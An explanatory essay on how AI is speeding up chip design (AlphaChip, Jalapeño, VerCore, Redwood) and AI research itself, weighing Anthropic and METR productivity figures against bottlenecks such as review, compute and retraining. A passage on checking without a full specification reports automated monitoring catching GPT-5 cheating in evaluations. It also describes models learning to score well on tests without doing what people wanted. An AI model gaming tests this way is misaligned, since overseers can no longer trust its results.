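Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues (2002), in *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, attribute the industry's growth principally to its ability to make features smaller. Their figures for memory chips allow a rough breakdown. The number of bits on a new chip rose by 59% a year, or fourfold every three years. In the same three years, features shrank by about 30% in each direction, so about twice as many fitted in the same area. The chips also became about 1.4 times as large, leaving another factor of 1.4 to explain:

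4 ≈ 2 × 1.4 × 1.4

The last factor presumably came mostly from more compact memory cells. Smaller features therefore provided half of the growth, measured in doublings, while larger chips and better cells provided about a quarter each. Larger chips also depended mainly on better manufacturing, because a factory has to keep a bigger area free of defects. Even the improvement in cells depended little on automated design, since people can design a memory cell by hand.

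Processors' transistor counts depended even more on manufacturing. Allan and colleagues found that the transistors in logic circuits were shrinking only as fast as factories could print smaller features. The number of transistors on a processor of fixed size could double only when a new manufacturing process arrived.

Design contributed more to speed. Clock speeds had roughly doubled with each generation, whereas smaller transistors alone would ideally have made them 1.4 times as fast. The other factor of 1.4, about half of the growth measured in doublings, came partly from architects dividing instructions into shorter steps and partly from running chips at higher voltages than ideal scaling called for. This made chips much hotter. Allan and colleagues warned that if it continued, chips would eventually use more than 25 times as much power as their packages could handle.

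These shares don't measure the value of design tools, because a new process is of little use if nobody can design chips for it. But the tools mostly helped designers get closer to the density a process allowed, and didn't raise that limit. Computational lithography is the main exception, since factories could not have printed the smallest features without it.

Manufacturing now provides much less of the growth in transistor counts than it used to. A14 fits nearly 20% more circuitry in the same area, so a company that wants to double its transistor count needs about 1.7 times as much silicon. Companies can spread the extra silicon over several pieces in one package, as AMD does with its MI455X, but each chip takes a larger share of the wafers that factories can supply.

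## What has changed since AI models began designing chips?

AI models can now do much of the work between a written specification and a finished layout, and they have cut some of it from months to weeks or days. They haven't shortened manufacturing. People still decide what to build, and conventional software still does most of the measuring and checking. No project has clearly shown an AI model improving the chips later used to train its successor.

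Earlier programs also searched for better circuits, but they followed rules that programmers wrote. Google's AlphaChip instead learned to arrange components by practicing. More recent systems use large language models, which can read a specification, write RTL code, run the design tools and change the code based on the results.

### AlphaChip and its critics

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, Nature, 2021) described a program for placing a chip's macros. These are large blocks, such as memories, that have to fit among huge numbers of small gates. Google later named the program AlphaChip.

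The program starts with an empty grid and places one macro at a time. A conventional method then arranges groups of gates around the macros, and the program receives a score:

score = −(wire length + a × congestion + b × density)

Congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The weights a and b set how much each one affects the score. Suppose both are 0.5. A layout with a wire length of 100, congestion of 40 and density of 20 scores −130. Another layout with the same density has a wire length of 104 but congestion of only 20, so it gets a better score of −124. Over many attempts, the program learns which early choices lead to good scores. The score uses quick estimates because finishing every trial layout with the full design tools would take far too long.

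The researchers first trained the program on other TPU blocks. They reported that it could then lay out a new block in under six hours, and that its layouts matched or beat those of human experts in power use, speed and area. Engineers still supplied the circuit and completed the layout with commercial tools.

Kahng had welcomed the paper in a Nature commentary that he later retracted. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt parts of the method that Google hadn't released and tested it on public designs. Simulated annealing, the technique Intel had used on the 386, usually did better. They also found that Google's code started from component positions supplied by a commercial tool, and that its results got worse without them.

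Igor Markov, an engineer at Synopsys, criticized the Nature paper more broadly in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He argued that it left out data and details needed to confirm its results, and that existing software was faster and better.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Cheng's group had skipped the practice stage, which was central to the method. They said the group had also used about a twentieth as many processes to gather experience, stopped training too early, and tested on older manufacturing processes. They wrote that the starting positions only helped to group the gates, and that leaving them out did no harm. But Google had run the practice stage on private TPU designs, so outsiders couldn't repeat the original experiment exactly. Nature reviewed Google's original paper and did not retract it,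 but published an addendum.

Both sides have commercial interests. Synopsys sells rival software, and Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a company that applies AI to chip design. In *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, Sequoia, one of the company's investors, credits AlphaChip with shaping four generations of the TPU.

Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in real chips, though critics have a strong case that the published evidence doesn't show it to be better than the best alternatives. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaChip placed 25 blocks of the Trillium TPU, with wires 6.2% shorter on average than in human experts' layouts. That is about half the reduction that Kahng and colleagues measured from five years of improvements to one commercial tool, though the two comparisons used different designs and baselines.

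### Why Jalapeño took nine months, or sixteen

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is designed for inference, running a trained model to answer requests. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believed was a record for an advanced chip of this kind. The nine months run from the first RTL, in about February 2025, to tape-out in November 2025. Tape-out comes before any chip exists, although a line at the top of the announcement calls this period "design to production".

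Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months to the same tape-out, starting in mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. The company's timeline, as described in ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), puts the architectural concept in late 2024, so people were working out what to build before anyone wrote RTL. Going from concept to first chips took under 20 months. Figures of nine, 16 and 19 months all came up in *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, Lorica's (2026) interview with Richard Ho, the company's head of hardware. They can all be right because they measure different periods.

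By late August 2026, according to Shan and colleagues, engineers had spent only three months testing real Jalapeño chips. This suggests the chips arrived about six months after tape-out, although the company's timeline shows software running on them in early 2026. A second version was already in the factory, with changes that should deliver about 25% more performance per watt. OpenAI planned to start using Jalapeño by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expected most production to come in late 2027.

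Roach (2026), in *'This is how AI should be used'*, reports that OpenAI cut typical development times in half. If the nine months of design would otherwise have taken 18, the time from first RTL to first use would have been about 31 months instead of 22. Doubling the speed of design would then have made the whole project only about 1.4 times as fast.

### What AI contributed to Jalapeño

About 100 people worked on the chip at OpenAI. They chose the architecture and did the core design, while Broadcom contributed the networking technology and the physical design, which turns the circuits into a layout. Celestica worked on the boards and racks. The project was also simpler because OpenAI had no older products to support. Shan and colleagues take the short schedule as evidence that AI is speeding up chip design, but they also credit a large budget, practical decisions and a very good team.

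AI models helped mainly with writing, measuring and improving circuits. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* quotes Ho as saying at an industry event that his engineers ran hundreds of AI agents on verification, timing and area. The engineers used an internal model with XLS, a language for describing hardware, and could make major changes until the day they froze the RTL.

The best-documented results are for arithmetic circuits. *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives details from a technical report that OpenAI published that November. The company started using GPT-4o on the design in early 2025. In one case a model redesigned a multiplier to take up about 15% less area and finish in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by AI shrank the unit for matrix calculations by about 10% and the unit for vector calculations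 by about 13%. In August it had estimated 8% for the vector unit.

Arithmetic circuits suit this kind of search. Software can check a new multiplier's answers against the old one's and measure its area, so a model can try many versions without waiting for a person to judge them. But the percentage of area saved shrinks at each larger scale. If the matrix unit fills 30% of a chip, making it 10% smaller saves only 3% of the chip's area. The area estimates also cover only the standard gates, not large memories.

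OpenAI says that tests on the manufactured chips confirmed the changes. This is good evidence that the circuits work, but nobody built a second Jalapeño without AI's help for comparison. In an interview covered by Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, Brockman, the company's president, said the models had saved weeks and that he didn't think any of their optimizations were beyond human designers. Saving weeks would explain only a small part of the difference between nine and 18 months.

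AI may have helped more after the chips arrived. An AI chip needs kernels, small programs that carry out the main calculations, and can run far below its potential if the kernels are badly arranged. In one example, AI raised a kernel from 0.31% of its theoretical limit to 88.94% in about 40 hours. Much of this 287-fold gain comes from the slow starting point, because OpenAI's method starts with code that merely gives correct answers. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) provides a fairer comparison, in which kernels written by AI for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by experts.

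The same report says that engineers using AI got three models that weren't in the original plan running well within two months. Engineers can make software gains like these without waiting for new chips to be manufactured.

Jalapeño's overall performance is a poor measure of what AI contributed. OpenAI reports that the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but the company supplied the numbers. Shan and colleagues think Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are a fairer comparison, since they use the latest memory, as Jalapeño does. People also made the main architectural choices, such as keeping data close to the circuits that use it.

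### Improving another company's chips

In November 2026 OpenAI described similar work with AMD. Its models rewrote the RTL of important blocks in AMD's next flagship graphics processor, which AMD's engineers had already optimized heavily. The rewritten blocks were up to 14% better on a combined measure of power, performance and area (PPA). OpenAI says this took less than five months and would usually take about a year, which makes this part of the work about 2.4 times as fast.

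The 14% improvement reported in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) is the best result for individual blocks of the GPU, though the headline could suggest that the whole processor improved by that much. AMD also confirmed gains of less than 10% on parts of its next flagship central processor.

AMD put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacture and saved others for later versions. Its decision to use them is stronger evidence than OpenAI's description of its own chip, since AMD had good engineers to compare the models with and would lose money from any mistake. AMD isn't a neutral judge, though, because OpenAI is one of its customers. Neither company has reported results from finished chips.

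OpenAI also tried its models on RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions that a processor executes. The models improved existing open-source processor cores and, in a separate test, designed a core from a specification. The November report presents this work as progress with GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than the one first used on Jalapeño. Outsiders can examine open cores much more easily than AMD's private designs, but the models' training data may also have included similar cores.

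### A processor from 219 words

The start-up Verkor tried to automate every step from specification to layout. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026, *Design Conductor*) gave an AI agent a 219-word document describing a simple RISC-V processor. Twelve hours later the agent had produced several complete layouts of the processor, which Verkor calls VerCore. The best reached 1.48 gigahertz in the design tools' timing analysis, below the target of 1.6.

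The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, wrote the RTL and tested each part. It then ran programs on the simulated processor and compared the results with those from Spike, a trusted software model of how a RISC-V processor should behave.

One of its mistakes was in how VerCore handled jumps. A processor like VerCore fetches the next instruction before it finishes the current one. If the program jumps to a different place, the processor has to discard the instruction it already fetched, and VerCore failed to do so. The agent noticed that a value had gone to the wrong register, traced the signals clock cycle by clock cycle, and found the broken logic. Verification engineers spend much of their time on this sort of debugging, though on much more complex designs.

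The agent also built complete versions of several alternatives. For example, a chip can be designed to lose either one or two clock cycles at each jump, and losing only one makes a critical signal path longer. Human teams often have to choose based on an estimate because finishing both designs would take too long. The agent took both kinds through layout and found that the one-cycle version could meet its timing target.

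People's main contribution was the specification, which had to be very precise. For example, it required the processor to average no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. Without that requirement, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. The agent also reasoned badly about hardware at times. It once assumed that fewer lines of dependent code would make a signal path shorter, as if the circuit ran its code one line after another. The agent eventually corrected such mistakes using timing reports from the design tools, but it wasted computation on them. Krishna and colleagues think experienced architects will remain critical for this reason.

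Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* compares the 12 hours with the 18 to 36 months that commercial chips usually take, but the two jobs are very different. VerCore's layout is 70 micrometres wide, and an area the size of a large AI chip could hold more than 150,000 copies. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* notes that nobody has manufactured it. The layout uses an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, which no factory runs, so the tests don't show whether a real chip would work at that speed.

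Hsu, an independent researcher, got a similar result with fewer resources. *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* describes using one workstation and a consumer AI subscription to take a comparable processor to a layout for the same imaginary manufacturing process. This makes Verkor's result more believable but less special. Critics also suggested that the task was easy because AI models had probably learned from open RISC-V designs.

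In *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), an improved version of Verkor's agent worked for about 80 hours on an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method of compressing the data that a language model keeps while it writes. The agent had far fewer existing designs of this kind to copy, so the task is a better test of whether it can design something new.

Small designs of this type can reach a factory. NYU Tandon's *From "Chip Chat" to "Chip In Hand"* describes an earlier chip that researchers designed by conversing with a language model and then had manufactured. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends, directed a group of AI agents that developed a small system, with mathematical proofs about its layers. The design joined a shared manufacturing run five weeks after the project began.

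### Redwood and the wait for design tools

Architect Labs used AI to design a more complicated chip, Redwood, an inference accelerator for robots and drones. According to a summary of *Redwood* (2026), two human architects wrote a specification, and an AI system generated everything else in under two weeks, including the RTL, the test environments, the formal proofs and the software needed to run AI models on the design.

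Redwood runs an AI model at 250 megahertz on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip. This is much stronger evidence that the design works than a simulation of separate blocks. But the company hasn't manufactured Redwood as a dedicated chip, and Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection". According to R&D World, the company estimated Redwood's figures for a Samsung 8-nanometre process from the FPGA measurements, then compared those estimates with measurements of a real Nvidia product.

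Redwood's checks were also less independent than VerCore's. VerCore's reference, Spike, existed before the agent started work, so the agent's misunderstandings couldn't affect it. Redwood's AI system wrote the design, the tests and the proofs, so if it misread the specification, it could have made the same mistake in all of them. Running a real AI model on the FPGA would reveal some of these errors, but not those in situations that the model never creates.

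Redwood's designers still have to wait for the EDA tools, whose running time limits how often the AI system can revise the full chip. If the system spends one hour changing the code and the tools take ten hours to process the whole design, each round takes 11 hours. Making the AI ten times faster would cut that to 10 hours and 6 minutes, a reduction of less than 9%. The system can test small blocks more quickly, but timing and wiring problems often appear only when the blocks are combined.

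### Which steps became shorter?

Writing RTL became much faster, at least for small and medium-sized designs with a clear specification. So did optimizing arithmetic circuits, finding the causes of failures in simple processors, and writing the first efficient software for a new chip. In each case the AI gets quick and fairly reliable feedback, such as a circuit's measured area or a reference answer.

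There is less evidence about verification of large commercial chips. OpenAI's agents helped with it, but the company hasn't published how many hours they saved or how many faults they missed. Verkor predicts that teams will be able to take the most complex chips to tape-out in three to six months. A processor designed in 12 hours is weak support for that forecast, because the number of interactions to check grows so quickly with size. Krishna and colleagues also report that their agent could fix faults in the code of a much more complex processor. That is more relevant, but they say the agent still needs an architect experienced in that kind of design.

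Deciding what to build didn't get much faster in any of these projects, and it may now take a larger share of people's time. Manufacturing didn't get faster either. Jalapeño apparently took six months to go from tape-out to first tests, which is close to the usual time for making and packaging an advanced chip. The whole project spans about two years, from the concept in late 2024 to the start of use planned for the end of 2026. That is impressive for a new team's first product, but it is within the 18 to 36 months that Krishna and colleagues give for bringing a leading chip to market.

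### Has an AI improved the hardware that trained its successor?

GPT-4o helped design OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, and by June 2026 engineering samples were running a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark. This comes close to completing the loop in which AI models help design the hardware for their successors, but only for running models. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that the chip isn't designed for training new ones, so the company still depends heavily on Nvidia.

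An inference chip could still help indirectly. Companies now train models partly by having them attempt many tasks, which requires a lot of inference, and cheaper inference also lets them run more AI systems on research. OpenAI also describes a less direct route, in which better chips lead to better products and the revenue pays for the next generation of chips. But OpenAI was still preparing to deploy Jalapeño in late 2026, so none of these benefits could yet have been large. This loop is also slower than the release of new models, since OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o several times by the time the chip was ready for use.

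The changes to AMD's graphics processor could help AI improve itself more directly, since companies can train models on such chips. That would require AMD to manufacture the improved design and OpenAI to train a new model on it. Even then, the benefit would depend on how much the AI's changes speed up training, which could be far less than the 14% gain on the best block.

Google has the strongest claim so far. It used AlphaChip to design parts of Trillium and then trained Gemini 2.0, a family of language models, on Trillium chips, so an AI system contributed to hardware that trained a later AI system. But Gemini isn't AlphaChip's successor, and training it didn't make AlphaChip better at placing macros. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported a closer case, in which AlphaEvolve, an agent built on Gemini models, removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. If Google trained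 a later Gemini on that TPU, Gemini would have helped improve the hardware used to train its own successor, though the gain from one simplified circuit would probably be tiny.

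## Do the same limits appear in AI research?

AI research has slow steps much like those of chip design. Someone has to check the results, people review the code, and training a large model takes months, as fabrication does. The limits are looser, though, because researchers can try ideas on small models first and run better software on computers they already have. AI systems may also take over some of the judgement that chip designers never handed to their tools. But so far, overall progress has sped up much less than coding has.

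### How much more are researchers getting done?

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. If anything, 80% is too low, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code, and ordinary programs, not people, wrote some of the rest.

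The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to work out what the eightfold rise in code implies for research. The discussion of Kwa's model includes a limiting case in which a researcher spends half their time coding and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects, and so would produce at most twice as much code. Likewise, code could rise eightfold only if the other work had taken no more than an eighth of the time. More likely, people now write more code for each project, for example to test more ideas or to build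 tools they used to do without.

Some of the extra code is valuable. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic lists this among the jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, so it didn't save four years on any planned work.

In March 2026 Anthropic also asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, than they would have with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety group with no connection to the Redwood chip, asks what the exact question was and how long people spent answering it. In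 July METR (2026) compared the fourfold figure with a self-reported gain of about twofold from its own research, and noted that both reports recommend a great deal of caution. In May METR had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey as weak evidence because of its small sample and its framing.

A controlled trial would be better evidence, but trials can err in the opposite direction. In February 2026 METR reported that its trial with software developers probably gave only a lower bound on AI's benefit, because the trial tended to lose the developers and tasks that AI would help most. Lower pay may have contributed, since METR offered $50 an hour, down from $150 in its first trial.

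### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

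As with the 287-fold gain on one of Jalapeño's kernels, the number depends on how slow the starting code was. Anthropic cautions against reading it as a speedup of real training. Comparing it with the results of earlier models and of a person on the same task is more informative. However, METR points out that agents might solve many textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimized algorithms that leading companies use.

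Another experiment gave Claude agents more freedom. The question was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was the result the weak supervisor would get on its own, and the ceiling was the result of training the strong model on correct answers. The score was the share of that gap a method could close:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, a result of 70% recovers half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, and their computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. If the two people worked 40 hours each, the agents worked ten times as long in total, so some of their advantage came from working more hours.

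The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the results. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production-scale models. Chip designers have a similar problem when a block passes its own tests but fails in the full chip.

### Time horizons

METR has tested AI models on a much wider range of tasks. It first times skilled people on each task. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

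*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But people differ so much in speed that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

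Multiplying a task's length by a given factor doesn't add a fixed amount of difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

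A model with a 27-hour time horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length. If a company gives it a hundred such tasks, a person or an automated system has to find out which roughly fifty failed.

### Are the models improving twice as fast?

METR came closer to measuring the pace of research when its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

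Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR based its estimate on AECI, an Anthropic index that combines many capability tests. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute.

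The gain therefore shrinks from eightfold in code to perhaps fourfold in people's output and about twofold in the models' progress. These figures measure different things over different periods, but Amdahl's law would predict a pattern like this. Jalapeño's savings also looked smaller when measured against the whole chip instead of one unit.

Outsiders can't check METR's estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR had not yet found any bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers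 described "signs of life".

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's faster progress may instead come from a change in training that OpenAI had made earlier. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to work through a problem before they answer. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025.

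METR thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so both explanations could be partly right, but they lead to different expectations. After OpenAI's jump, its models kept improving at a roughly constant rate. If Anthropic's acceleration had the same cause, its pace should level off too, whereas automation should keep raising the pace as the models get better at research.

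### Checking without a full specification

Some AI research is as easy to check as an arithmetic circuit. A faster version of a training program should give the same results as the old one, so software can compare them. Other experiments aim to improve a number, such as pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. For each word or part of a word, the loss is:

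loss = −log₂(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to what actually came next. The loss is 3 bits if p is 1/8 and 2 bits if p is 1/4. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text, and a lower average means better prediction.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches the model to write code or solve science problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cites his example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which did better in pretraining than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on AECI, against 149 for o3.

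The two measures can also move at very different speeds. METR estimated that since the start of 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling four to ten times as fast as it did between 2022 and 2025, without a matching acceleration in what its models could do. Researchers haven't agreed on why. A laboratory that judged its progress by loss alone could greatly overestimate how much its research was speeding up.

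Nobody has written a full specification for a good AI model. A chip's specification can also be incomplete, as some of Intel's escaped faults showed, but it does define the correct result of a division. Developers have no equivalent definition of "helpful" or "honest", so they test samples of a model's behaviour and infer the rest.

A system that optimizes a measure may find ways to improve it without doing what people wanted. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that automated monitoring detected many cases of cheating during METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Chip tools also optimize imperfect measures, such as AlphaChip's quick estimates of wire length and congestion, but the layout then has to pass timing and layout checks, and engineers can test the manufactured chip. An AI model that has learned to do well on tests without doing what people wanted may keep doing well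 on them, and people may not discover the problem until they rely on the model for something else.

Using AI models as judges makes checking faster but less independent. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but a Claude model judged which sessions succeeded. A similar concern applies to the Redwood chip, because one AI system wrote both the design and its tests.

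The difficulty of checking answers already affects where AI improves fastest. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress had sped up on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can easily confirm a right answer. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks without such a check. So AI might become very good at the parts of research with clear answers while the rest takes up a growing share of people's time.

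### Who reads the code?

Engineers at Anthropic now spend more time directing Claude and reviewing its work than typing code. If review once took a tenth of an engineer's time, reading eight times as much code at the same speed would take four fifths of it, and reading sixteen times as much would take more time than the engineer has. Anthropic warns that human review will limit AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and the company has begun to run into this problem.

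Chip designers could stop reading the gates that synthesis produced because equivalence checking compares them with the RTL. Much research code is meant to do something new, so it has no older version to match. Tests still help, but, like simulation, they cover only the cases someone thought to run.

Anthropic has responded by having Claude do some of the reviewing. It checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before the code can merge. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on the claude.ai website.

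But the reviewer would also have missed the other two thirds. If engineers merge eight times as much code and it contains serious bugs at the same rate as before, a reviewer that catches a third of them leaves about 5.3 times as many as there used to be:

8 × 2/3 ≈ 5.3

Anthropic hasn't said whether the rate stayed the same, though it reports that many of its staff think Claude's code is now roughly as good as people's. It also gives no figure for false alarms, which can waste a lot of engineers' time in chip verification. The old bugs were in code written by people, and Claude may be worse at finding bugs in its own code, since the misunderstanding that caused a bug could also make Claude miss it in review.

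People have to review ideas as well as code. Anthropic's staff now produce far more proposals, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Few chip designers can explain every transistor in a modern processor either, but they have tools, developed over decades, for proving properties of circuits they don't fully understand.

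### Training runs as fabrication

Like chip fabrication, a large training run is slow and expensive, and a mistake may not show until late. Researchers usually give its size in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A chip that carried out 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 7,900 years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs. If 100,000 such chips shared the work perfectly, they would need 29 days.

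Kaplan revealed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, used less than that. He attributes most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more compute. Epoch AI explains this progress in terms of the compute that better software saves in reaching the same level of capability. If an old method needs 10²⁵ operations to produce a model and a new one needs a quarter as many to match it, the gain is fourfold.

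According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded from the same data that as AI takes on more of the research into algorithms, progress may keep speeding up even if training runs don't get much larger. Chipmakers had no comparable way to avoid the limits of manufacturing.

Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it for experiments and the final training run, and AI agents that propose experiments need it too. A company whose agents suggest ten times as many experiments can't run them all unless it gets more chips or reduces the compute each experiment needs. Making more chips requires more factories, so AI research still depends partly on the slow loop of designing and making chips. Anthropic lists the pace of chip fabrication and the expansion of the electricity grid among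 the things that could stall AI progress.

Retraining causes another delay. Getting the full benefit of a better pretraining method usually requires training a new model from scratch. If a new model needs three months of research and three months of training, making the research ten times faster cuts the total from 6 months to 3.3, a speedup of only 1.8 times.

However, a developer can shorten a training run in a way that a factory can't shorten its 1,400 steps. If better methods double the efficiency of training, the developer can train an equally good model in six weeks instead of three months. If research were also ten times faster, the whole cycle would take 1.8 months, making it 3.3 times faster than before. But a developer that uses the efficiency gain to finish sooner can't also use it to make the model more capable. Developers can therefore partly choose how much retraining slows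 progress.

They can also improve a model without repeating pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, yet their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Radar Digital attributes the increase to reinforcement learning. Improving this later stage of training is more like writing better software for an existing chip than manufacturing a new one.

### What a small experiment can tell you

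AI researchers can test many ideas without a large training run. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations each. A single run of 10²⁶ operations would use as much compute as ten million of their largest models. Even a tiny model is a real model that researchers can train and test, whereas chip designers mostly have to rely on slow simulations.

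Patel and Han combined each year's published training methods with each year's public data, from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of what people call algorithmic progress may therefore come from collecting and filtering text. AI systems can help with that work, but it is different from inventing a new algorithm.

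Small experiments can also mislead. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in runs of about 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. Researchers extrapolated the gain to about 91-fold at the scale on which the transformer's inventors introduced it in 2017. Someone who tested it only at the smallest scale would have underestimated the gain at the 2017 scale by a factor of about 15. Other methods are harmful in small runs and help only in large ones, so a small experiment could lead researchers to reject a good idea.

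In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers what this means for a company that automates its research but can't get much more compute. Some of the efficiency gains that companies have measured came from using new methods at larger scales. In Davidson's made-up example, a company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ operations and its 2026 model with three times as many. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead tests the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, so the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient at that scale.

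Davidson thinks the real correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time. He is guessing about what companies do internally, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. The correction can still be large for a single important idea, as it was for the transformer.

### Copying a better researcher

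A company can start using better AI software without waiting for a factory to make new chips. If engineers halve the computing power that an AI model needs, a company with 100,000 chips can install the new code and run twice as many copies of the model, perhaps the next day.

Copying also avoids the shortage of engineers that worried Intel when it designed the 486. A company with a capable AI researcher can start another copy whenever it has spare computing power. The new copy doesn't need years of training, and all later copies can do whatever one version learns to do.

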